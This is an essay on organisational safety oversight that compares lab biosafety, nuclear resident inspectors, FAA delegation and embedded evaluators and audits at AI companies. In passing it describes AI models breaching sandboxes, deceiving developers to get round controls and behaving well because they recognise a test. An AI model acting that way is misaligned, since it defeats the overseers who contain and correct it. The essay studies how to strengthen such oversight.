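The sociologists Ruthanne Huising and Susan Silbey studied how people follow laboratory safety rules during routine work. From 2001 to 2007, they and a team of fieldworkers observed a university they call Eastern, which had more than 500 laboratories. Some of the team sat in on the committees designing a new safety system, while others worked in laboratories and waited for the changes to arrive. They tracked more than 30 practical questions from when someone first asked them until they were settled.

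The university had a clean environmental record, but in 1999 federal inspectors recorded more than 3,000 violations there in five days, all but one of them minor. The inspectors were concerned that nobody could show who was responsible for what. The university agreed to build a management system with manuals, checklists and a database. It moved responsibility from its safety specialists to the academic departments, which hired coordinators with some laboratory experience to do the daily checks.

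The coordinators found the new documents almost useless. One item was whether chemicals were "stored appropriately when not in use", but the documents did not define "appropriately" or "not in use". A bottle might count as not in use after five minutes or after several hours. City rules required clear corridors, so scientists wanted to know how many feet to keep clear. The safety specialist could not give them a number, because he judged each corridor by its building, its occupants and what they did there.

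Huising and Silbey (2011), in *Governing the gap*, argue that a better checklist would not have solved this. People who write rules have to describe work in general, so their rules cannot fit every sink, corridor or bottle that others work with. The gap between formal rules and real work, which Meyer and Rowan called decoupling, therefore appears even where everyone wants to comply, as the managers at Eastern did.

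One of the longest inquiries began when a researcher asked what could go down the drain. The coordinators heard conflicting advice about blood, bleach and acid, so they asked scientists, specialists, maintenance staff and a coordinator's spouse. They learned that many scientists poured chemicals away freely because they believed a tank in the basement made the waste harmless. One old building used to have a treatment system, and several from the 1960s had tanks of limestone chips that neutralised acid. Later renovations had removed some tanks and disconnected others, but scientists who changed buildings had kept their old habits and taught them to their students.

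The coordinators visited the laboratories, noticed small drains in the cabinets and asked where the pipes went. They found that some of the people working there were relying on a tank that no longer existed. They would not have learned this from a training database, which might have shown only that everyone had completed their waste training.

They then had a sticker put above the sinks, listing 11 kinds of substance that anyone could pour down the drain. The specialists objected that no single list could be right for every building. The coordinators agreed, but preferred a cautious list that people would follow, with exceptions where they knew the plumbing. Huising and Silbey call this approach relational regulation, in which people who understand both the work and the rules keep the two close without expecting a perfect match.

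They identify three conditions that made it possible: the coordinators knew that federal inspectors would return, they had few scheduled duties, and their managers did not interfere. Unscheduled time is probably the easiest of these for a company to lose, because an hour spent asking about pipes looks unproductive on a timesheet. Senior managers at Eastern attributed the best coordinators' work to personal talent and did not notice how much they had learned from one another.

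The government declared the university compliant in the seventh year, which is some evidence of success, but the study covers one unusually committed institution and does not compare accident rates. The method would suit AI containment well. In the invented case, someone with a free afternoon and permission to question both teams could have found the package server's route to the internet.

### Once a year or twice a month

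Huising also compared two groups of specialists who oversaw the same 71 laboratories at Eastern. Biosafety officers handled biological materials, and health physicists handled radioactive ones. The two groups had similar training and formal powers but had chosen to work differently. The biosafety officers concentrated on expert advice and left waste collection and deliveries to others, so they usually entered a laboratory only for annual inspections and training. The health physicists collected the waste, delivered supplies and wiped floors to test for contamination, so they came in two or three times a month.

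The biosafety officers tried to treat the scientists as equals and read their papers, but they knew little about daily laboratory life. One could not tell a student the right place to put a needle contaminated with both blood and radioactive material. In another case, an officer found beer in a laboratory fridge and went straight to the principal investigator. A health physicist would have spoken to the people in the room and known whether this happened regularly or was a single lapse.

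Researchers complained among themselves about both the biosafety officers and the health physicists, but they took only their complaints about the biosafety officers to management. Managers then made the officers write down their procedures so that generalists could take over much of the work. The health physicists kept their independence. They had built up goodwill by doing favours, such as changing filthy air filters or lending a professor their own laboratory.

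By visiting often, they also learned which laboratories needed closer attention. A health physicist with 40 years at Eastern watched for tense laboratories that were close to a discovery or a publication, because people there made mistakes. "I need to look closer, go more often," he said. CDC's flu laboratory fit this description in January 2014, when a major meeting was a few weeks away. An annual inspection would have fallen in that month only by chance.

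The study measured complaints and professional independence, so it cannot show that the health physicists prevented more accidents. They also had the advantage of the Geiger counter, which finds radioactive contamination in seconds, while no similar device finds a stray virus. Their informality had a drawback, because if you fix a problem on the spot, one of them explained, "there is no record". That keeps researchers friendly, but it deprives everyone else of the kind of small reports that Naval Reactors uses to detect falling standards. An AI safety officer could avoid this by recording the problem without the researcher's name.

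Eastern's specialists had also not written down much of their knowledge, and some would not share it with the coordinators. Written procedures would have helped. Forms and databases work well for tracking who has trained and which permits have expired, but somebody still has to visit to learn what people do between inspections.

### Who gets the blame

"Safety culture" became a popular explanation for accidents around the time of this fieldwork. Silbey, in *Talking about safety and culture*, reports that more than 2,250 articles used the term between 2000 and 2007, compared with 570 in the decade before. In *Taming Prometheus*, Silbey (2009) criticises much of this talk, arguing that managers and engineers often reduce culture to the attitudes of individual workers, usually those with the least authority. Efforts to improve safety then focus on those attitudes rather than on the budget, the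 deadline or the decision to use a dangerous technology at all.

Silbey sees talk of safety culture as a step backwards. From the late nineteenth century, regulation, insurance and workers' compensation had spread the cost of industrial accidents across firms and society, regardless of who was careless. Talk of safety culture returns responsibility to the individual, even though the technologies have become more hazardous. People who talk about safety culture also tend to assume that everyone in an organisation wants the same thing. Silbey thinks that open conflict between groups with different interests, each with some power, can make technology safer.

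CDC's response to the accidents partly supports her. After the flu accident became known, the agency's director said it needed to look at its "culture of safety" and called for discipline of staff who knowingly broke protocol or failed to report, according to Medical Xpress (2014). It is easier to discipline a scientist who hurries to a meeting than to decide that the division has promised the World Health Organization too much data.

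Describing a safety problem as one of "culture" need not shift blame onto junior staff. CDC's outside advisers used the word, but they began with the leadership and asked for central funding. CDC's own reports recommended cutting lower-priority work and considered having fewer laboratories handle select agents. A better test of a reform is whether it changes anything for the people who set deadlines and budgets. At an AI company, a later launch date or a second analyst at weekends would pass that test, but a course on vigilance for on-call analysts would not.

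### Experts, safety officers and invisible hazards

The flu scientist and the AI research engineer who starts a test are both experts with a deadline, and both know the work better than the person who checks it. *Co-opting regulation*, which draws on 17 months in a bioscience laboratory, found that scientists used their own judgement to fit safety rules into their expert practice, so they followed some rules more closely than others. That judgement is often good, but it failed at CDC when a scientist applied knowledge of one bacterium to another. AISI similarly kept internet settings for stronger models that it had judged acceptable for weaker ones.

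Safety officers usually have less status than the experts they oversee. Researchers at Eastern called the health physicists a nuisance, and Huising and Silbey (2013) found in *Constructing Consequences for Noncompliance* that professors were largely shielded from the consequences of breaking safety rules. *Repositioning Biosafety From a Compliance Burden to National Strategic Infrastructure* (2026) also concludes that American biosafety staff often lack the authority to act decisively. AI companies publish too little about the training and rank of their oversight staff for outsiders to tell whether they have more status than biosafety staff. A company could raise their status by hiring some of them from its own researchers, as the advisers suggested at CDC, and by ensuring that a year in oversight does not harm a research career.

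Staff in both fields rely on indirect signs because they can't see spores or a model's intentions. AI staff have better records. CDC had to use door-card data to reconstruct a morning's work that nobody had written down, whereas an AI company can store every command an agent runs. Somebody still has to read those commands before the evidence is destroyed, as can happen when a lab sterilises its materials or a company deletes old logs.

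The main difference between a pathogen and an advanced AI system is that the AI system might look for a way out. A pathogen can spread through any gap that people leave, but it does not imitate a dead sample or persuade the scientist to skip the filter. CDC can establish that boiling for ten minutes kills anthrax and rely on that result next year. An AI company that tests a sandbox against one model learns less about whether it will contain the next, which may try other routes or behave well because it recognises the test. The people who check the sandbox need to visit often, as health physicists do, but they cannot trust the model's own account of its work the way a health physicist might trust a familiar researcher's.

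## Outside inspectors and legal duties at nuclear plants and AI companies

At least two government inspectors work full time at every operating nuclear power plant in the United States. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses the plants, began posting these resident inspectors in the late 1970s and expanded the programme after the Three Mile Island accident. They see the daily work more often than the health physicists at Eastern did. In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let outsiders work inside their companies in a similar way.

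### A resident inspector's day

A resident inspector usually starts in the control room, reading the night's logs, checking the instruments and asking operators about anything odd. The inspector then reads the condition reports, in which plant staff record faults and mistakes, and often attends the managers' morning meeting. Inspectors spend much of the remaining time watching tests and repairs, or walking through the plant to check that the condition of the equipment matches the records. Specialists visit from regional offices to examine subjects such as radiation protection, and the NRC publishes both groups' findings.

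Federal regulations entitle resident inspectors to "immediate unfettered access, equivalent to access provided regular plant employees". Plant staff are forbidden to warn one another that an inspector has arrived. Because an inspector may walk in at any time, a plant cannot pick its best people for the visit, as Air Force units could for an inspection they had known about for months. Resident inspectors cannot close a plant themselves. They take their concerns to managers at a regional office, and the NRC can order a shutdown.

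An inspector who works beside the same people for years may come to like them and accept their explanations too readily, and old faults may start to look normal. The NRC therefore moves resident inspectors after at most seven years at a site. It also bars them from owning shares in the companies they inspect. A drawback of rotation is that a newcomer may not know how long a filter used to last before it clogged.

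### The hole at Davis-Besse

Filters were one of the warning signs at Davis-Besse, a nuclear plant on Lake Erie in Ohio. The plant's cooling water contained boric acid, which helps control the nuclear reaction. The water was under high pressure in a steel vessel. Metal tubes called nozzles passed through the vessel's lid to carry the control rods.

In early 2001 another plant found cracks that could make a nozzle break off. In August the NRC asked the plants most at risk to inspect their nozzles by the end of the year. FirstEnergy, which ran Davis-Besse, wanted to wait for a refuelling shutdown due at the end of March 2002. NRC staff drafted an order to close the plant by 31 December, but the agency never issued it and instead agreed to let the plant run until 16 February.

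In March, workers repairing a nozzle found that leaking acid had eaten a hole about the size of a football through the lid, which was more than six inches thick. Only a stainless steel lining about three-eighths of an inch thick held back the water, and it had begun to bulge. A later analysis for the NRC estimated that the lining might have lasted another two to 13 months of operation, so it would probably have held past FirstEnergy's preferred date, but with little time to spare. The plant stayed shut for two years.

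The corrosion had gone on for years while inspectors were on site. Filters in the plant's radiation monitors had once lasted about a month, but by 1999 rust and boric acid were clogging them so quickly that staff changed them every couple of days. Workers also repeatedly had to clean acid off the air coolers. A photograph taken in 2000 showed rust-coloured deposits running down the lid. Plant staff blamed leaks from joints higher up, and thought that dry acid on hot metal would do little damage. FirstEnergy had repeatedly put off cutting larger openings that would have made the lid easier to inspect. Its own inquiry found that managers had concentrated on production and done the minimum to satisfy the regulator.

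The resident inspectors knew about several of these signs but did not realise what they meant together. The NRC considered Davis-Besse a good performer, and its regional office was busy with plants that looked worse. An NRC task force concluded in September 2002 that the agency, the plant and the industry had all failed to learn from earlier corrosion elsewhere, and that the NRC had not combined the information it already had about Davis-Besse. FirstEnergy made the NRC's job harder by giving it a misleading account of past inspections, and in 2006 the company agreed to pay $28 million in a settlement with prosecutors.

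In December 2002 the NRC's inspector general, who investigates the agency from within, reported that the NRC had postponed the shutdown largely to spare FirstEnergy the cost. The report also found that the agency seemed to have adopted "an unreasonably high burden of requiring absolute proof of a safety problem" before closing a plant. Richard Meserve, the NRC's chairman, disputed this and defended the decision as a reasonable judgement about safety. Even by his account, the agency had negotiated the shutdown date while the lid remained uninspected.

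Some of the reforms dealt with the missed pattern. Resident inspectors now screen new condition reports every day, and twice a year they review the records for trends that would not be visible in any single report. NRC training uses Davis-Besse as a case study. The agency also ordered much more thorough inspections of reactor lids. In 2006 it added safety culture to its routine oversight, so it can now ask for an outside assessment of a plant's culture after a series of findings about problems such as ignored warnings. Davis-Besse itself had to commission outside assessments every year for five years.

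### Inspectors on the manufacturer's payroll

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has too few engineers to check every part of a new airliner, so it lets some of the manufacturer's employees approve designs on its behalf. On the 737 MAX, these employees worked for Boeing managers. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of respondents said they had perceived undue pressure, according to a House of Representatives inquiry published in 2020. FAA officials did not fully understand a piece of flight-control software that later contributed to two crashes that killed 346 people.

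Delegation alone did not cause the crashes, and the FAA could hardly manage without some of it. In December 2020 Congress kept the system but required the FAA to approve each company employee who acts on its behalf, and made it an offence for managers to interfere with these employees' work. The law protects the people who do the checking, as the Navy does by keeping Naval Reactors' offices at shipyards separate from the shipyards' managers.

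### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

An embedded evaluator is an outside assessor who works inside an AI company with nearly the same access as an employee. Outside evaluators used to test mainly finished models, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face breach, which began much earlier in development. Many risks also depend on a company's procedures and norms as much as on the model. For example, it matters whether monitors cover every use of the model.

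Dario Amodei promised embedded evaluators at Anthropic on 12 September 2026, and Sam Altman promised the same for OpenAI. Later that month, executives of six companies signed a White House document pledging to work with an independent auditor or evaluator, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). The pledge is voluntary, and the companies choose the auditor or evaluator.

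Anthropic first chose the consulting firm Accenture, whose AI business, Faculty, will lead the work. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years. The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* reports that Anthropic will pay Accenture directly but thinks the money should eventually come from pooled or government sources.

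Anthropic and Accenture were already partners. Anthropic (2025) had announced a joint business group with Accenture and plans to train about 30,000 Accenture staff on Claude. On the day that Anthropic named Accenture as an evaluator, more than 100 AI researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, published an open letter on evaluator independence, which said that evaluators should not belong to AI companies, accept payment that depends on their findings, or "have other significant commercial business with them". Accenture seems to fail the last condition, as Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* also suggests. Faculty's staff may be honest, but a harsh report on Claude would hurt a product that their parent company, Accenture, helps customers adopt.

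Six employees of the outside evaluator METR have had desks, company hardware and access to internal systems at Anthropic since October. Anthropic cannot veto their findings. It can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR may criticise in public without revealing what they cover, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Earlier that week, Reuters had reported that Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking significant control over what reviewers could publish, so the terms seem to have improved during the negotiations. METR takes no money from AI companies or their executives, but its critics, including the former White House adviser David Sacks, point to its ties with Anthropic's staff and investors.

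Anthropic plans three levels of access for evaluators, with METR at the highest. Those at the lowest level carry out narrow investigations and need permission to publish. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological threats, is at the lowest level and is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of the August Risk Report.

OpenAI signed agreements for limited work with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire in November. METR is studying the largest reinforcement learning run, while Transluce has six weeks to assess OpenAI's alignment tests. Goodfire will help to monitor training, mainly to benefit OpenAI's own researchers. thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* compares Goodfire's role to contract work. Apollo's published terms are the most detailed. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four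 months investigating whether models try to subvert the controls on them.

| | NRC resident inspectors | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basis for being there | Federal law | Agreement with the company | Agreement with the company |
| Access | Equal to that of plant employees | Close to that of Anthropic's risk assessment teams, without customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture | Selected models, training data, records and monitoring systems |
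| Talking to staff | Anyone at the plant | Anthropic encourages staff to share information as they would with a colleague | People whom OpenAI selects |
| Publication | The NRC publishes inspection reports | No company veto, but narrow redactions | Two public reports, from which OpenAI may ask to remove confidential information |
| After a serious finding | The NRC can order a shutdown | METR can publish | Apollo can publish |

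Nuclear companies also pay for their own inspection, since the NRC recovers nearly all its budget through fees. But the NRC sets the fees and pays the inspectors, and a plant that dislikes its inspectors cannot hire others. Anthropic, by contrast, could let its agreement with Accenture lapse, or give METR less access next year. According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, a French news report, Anthropic compares its evaluators to the examiners that regulators place inside large banks, but admits that the parallel is imperfect. The biggest difference is surely that bank examiners have a regulator's authority.

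The rules on conversations could matter as much as access to computers. Apollo may not publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it another way. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how this limits its conclusions. The restriction protects OpenAI from rumours, but it would also make it hard to publish an account such as "I wanted to stop the run and my manager said no", which may exist only in two people's memories.

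Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently dismissed, reportedly over the sharing of information with outside collaborators, argued that the November terms would let the company hide whatever it wanted. They had worked closely on METR's inquiry into the July breach and know the company well, but they are in dispute with it. *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), published by Mother Jones, makes a similar criticism, and the magazine's parent company is suing OpenAI. The terms support much of what these critics say. None of the four assessments covers whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments, though thezvi considers checking this an evaluator's main job.

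By 4 December, Apollo was saying publicly that OpenAI had narrowed the work. Alex Meinke, its head of research, said OpenAI was treating the assignment as covering "one part of one model's training", according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026). Transluce also said it had less access than an employee. Apollo could complain because it had secured the right to describe the limits it faced.

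Access alone is not enough. The resident inspectors at Davis-Besse could go almost anywhere and still missed the corrosion, because nobody put the signs together. An embedded evaluator who spends four months on one model may miss a slow decline in how staff handle alerts, which a resident inspector has years to notice. But inspectors who stay for years can grow too close to the staff, and AI evaluators often come from the same small research community as the people they assess. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes rules on conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods, but the published arrangements include nothing like the seven-year limit for resident inspectors.

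### Legal duties on a company's organisation

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI has the most detailed rules on internal organisation. Signing is voluntary, but it gives companies a way to show they comply with the EU's AI Act. In the chapter on safety and security, signatories commit to "defining clear responsibilities" for serious risks at every level of the organisation, from the board to operational teams. They must separate the people who own a risk from those who monitor it and those who provide assurance, much as in the three lines of defence model. The people responsible must have enough staff, money, information and computing power. The requirement for computing power would have helped OpenAI's Superalignment team, which reportedly had too little.

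The code also commits companies to "promoting a healthy risk culture", so that those responsible take "a reasoned and balanced approach to systemic risk". Nobody could enforce this without knowing what evidence to look for, and the code suggests some, including anonymous surveys showing that staff are comfortable raising concerns, and reporting channels that people actually use. These are better evidence than a policy document, although staff who fear their managers may not trust an anonymous survey.

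The code is less precise about outside evaluators. It calls for "appropriate" access without specifying what that means in practice, according to *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026). Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute* (2026) reports that access must also be free.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large AI developers to write, publish and follow a safety framework. The framework must describe how the company is "instituting internal governance practices to ensure implementation of these processes", but the law leaves the choice of practices to the company.

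SB 53 also bars developers from silencing or punishing certain employees who report a "specific and substantial danger to the public health or safety" from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the law. Large developers must provide an anonymous internal channel, give the person who reported a monthly update, and inform directors every quarter. The protection covers employees "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". The on-call analyst in the invented case would qualify, but the engineer who maintains the package server might not, even though she knows it can reach the internet. If not, she would have to rely on California's general protection for employees who report suspected violations of law.

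Developers must report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it, or tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Most categories of critical safety incident require death, injury or catastrophic harm. Another covers a model that deceives its developer to get round controls, but only if this happens outside a test designed to elicit it and shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. OpenAI's lawyers could argue that the July breach fell outside the definition, since nobody was hurt and it happened during a hacking test. Others could answer that ExploitGym was never meant to elicit attacks on OpenAI's own controls. Claude's false tip to the Philadelphia police would almost certainly not qualify.

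New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, shortens the reporting time to 72 hours. A shorter deadline helps only once somebody has recognised an incident, and Anthropic's January break-in went unrecognised for about seven months. Illinois goes further on verification, as its law will require large developers to have an annual independent audit from 2028. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster, this is the first such requirement in any state.

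Legislators wrote most of these rules before the incidents of 2026. *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (New York State Assembly, 2026) called the summer's events "a warning shot to us all". California has since sued OpenAI. Attorney General Rob Bonta alleges that 80 incidents showed a loss of control and that the company's culture put growth and speed ahead of safety, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. If the case goes to trial, a court may have to decide what counts as evidence of a company's culture.

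### How courts came to accept visible structures

American courts have faced a similar question in employment law. The Civil Rights Act of 1964 banned discrimination at work but did not specify how employers should comply. The sociologist Lauren Edelman found that employers responded by creating visible structures, such as equal opportunity offices, written policies and complaint procedures. These showed attention to the law but, like the formal structures Meyer and Rowan described, could exist without changing how managers hired or promoted people.

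*When Organizations Rule* (2011), by Edelman and colleagues, analysed 1,024 federal employment discrimination decisions from 1965 to 1999. Over time, judges increasingly treated the existence of such structures as evidence that an employer had not discriminated, often without asking whether they worked. Employers had in effect helped to define compliance with the law. In 1998 the Supreme Court gave the practice a firmer basis in harassment cases. An employer could now defend itself against some claims by showing both that it had taken reasonable care and that the employee had unreasonably failed to use its complaint procedure. Having such a procedure was useful evidence of reasonable care.

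Edelman thought these structures sometimes had real effects. A complaint office with a determined head can change a company. But the judges in her sample deferred to such structures most when the people suing had little power, and when a case depended on features of the organisation that a judge could not observe directly.

Both conditions could easily apply to AI containment. A judge cannot watch analysts triage alerts, and the victim of a break-in may know almost nothing about the company whose model carried it out. The company can much more easily show a court its framework, safety committee and named risk officer. SB 53 may add to the problem because it holds companies to frameworks that they write themselves. The state can enforce a promise to pause a run within 30 minutes, but it can do little with a promise to respond "as appropriate". No court has yet ruled on such a framework, and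 judges may be more demanding after a serious accident than they were in ordinary employment disputes.

### What a risk culture score measures

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the published frameworks of 12 AI companies against 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34% and Cohere lowest at 8%, with a median of 18%. A company that adopted the best practice of every competitor would have scored 54%. Several companies have since revised their frameworks, so the ranking may have changed.

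The researchers scored risk culture, one of the governance topics in these ratings, like the other topics, from what each company had written. If a framework promises that staff can speak up without fear, an assessor can credit the promise but cannot tell whether anyone has spoken up. CDC's flu branch, which had more than 500 documents in its quality system, might have scored well on paper in the same year that a team leader kept quiet about a deadly virus.

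Stelling and her co-authors acknowledge this limit. They assess whether a commitment is present, not how good it is, and warn that documented commitments may not match practice. If regulators or investors went beyond this intended use and treated the score as a measure of culture, companies would have a reason to improve their documents, which is far easier than improving their practices.

Low scores are more informative than high ones because writing a commitment takes little effort. A company that has not done even that has probably not done the harder work either, although it may keep good practices private. Seven of the 12 companies scored zero on internal audit, and the median score for having a dedicated risk executive was also zero. The researchers found vague language where precision matters most. Many companies write that they "may consider" a pause, and the frameworks often do not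 make clear who makes the final decision.

### Auditing what people do

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose in *Frontier AI Auditing* that outside auditors examine whole companies, including their internal use of AI and how they make safety decisions. Auditors would have access to governance records, could interview staff, and could choose their own methods instead of confirming results the company had selected. They would compare their findings with the company's own claims, the law and good practice elsewhere.

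An auditor of OpenAI's 30-minute rule, for example, could take the last 20 severe alerts and use the logs to check how long each run continued. She could then ask several analysts separately what they think "false positive" means, since the rule depends on that term. METR has asked for similar powers after serious incidents, including access to full transcripts, staff interviews and permission to rerun the models involved, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*.

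Staff can rehearse their answers to interviewers, and the most important decision may have left no record, like the advice of 27 June that OpenAI's timeline omitted. A drill would test what interviews and records can't show, which is how staff respond to an alert. American nuclear plants hold a full emergency exercise every two years while federal evaluators watch, and mock attackers test the plants' guards at least every three years. An auditor could run an unannounced drill for an AI company's on-call staff. The company would need to agree in advance which run the auditor could interrupt, and somebody senior would have to know that the alert was a test.

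Brundage and colleagues set out four levels of assurance to show how much trust an audit deserves. The lowest matches the best current practice, in which auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. At the second level, auditors see more private information and examine the company as a whole. They recommend that the leading developers reach this level soon. At the highest level, auditors could rule out serious deception by the company, but nobody yet knows how to do this. OpenAI's November pilots involved selected staff and had a limited scope, so they look closer to the lowest level than to the second.

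They also worry that auditing could become "a checkbox exercise". To prevent this, they want auditors to disclose financial ties and observe cooling-off periods before moving between auditing and the companies they audit. Contracts would be standardised so that companies cannot shop for a lenient auditor. A separate body would inspect the auditors, as the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board does for the firms that audit American companies' accounts. Brundage has a stake in the idea because he founded AVERI, an institute that carries out such audits. But AVERI refuses cash from leading AI companies and took no payment for its audit work with Google DeepMind, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026).

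Timing may be the hardest part to get right. Brundage and his co-authors warn that an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks, because models and the software around them keep changing. The yearly audits in Illinois could therefore certify a sandbox that the company has since replaced, or one that no longer holds its newest model. Brundage and his co-authors suggest deep periodic reviews for things that change slowly, such as governance and safety culture, with extra reviews after a major release or a serious incident and automated checks in between. A resident inspector at a nuclear plant provides similar coverage between reviews by being on site when a filter starts to clog, as long as she knows how long the filter used to last.
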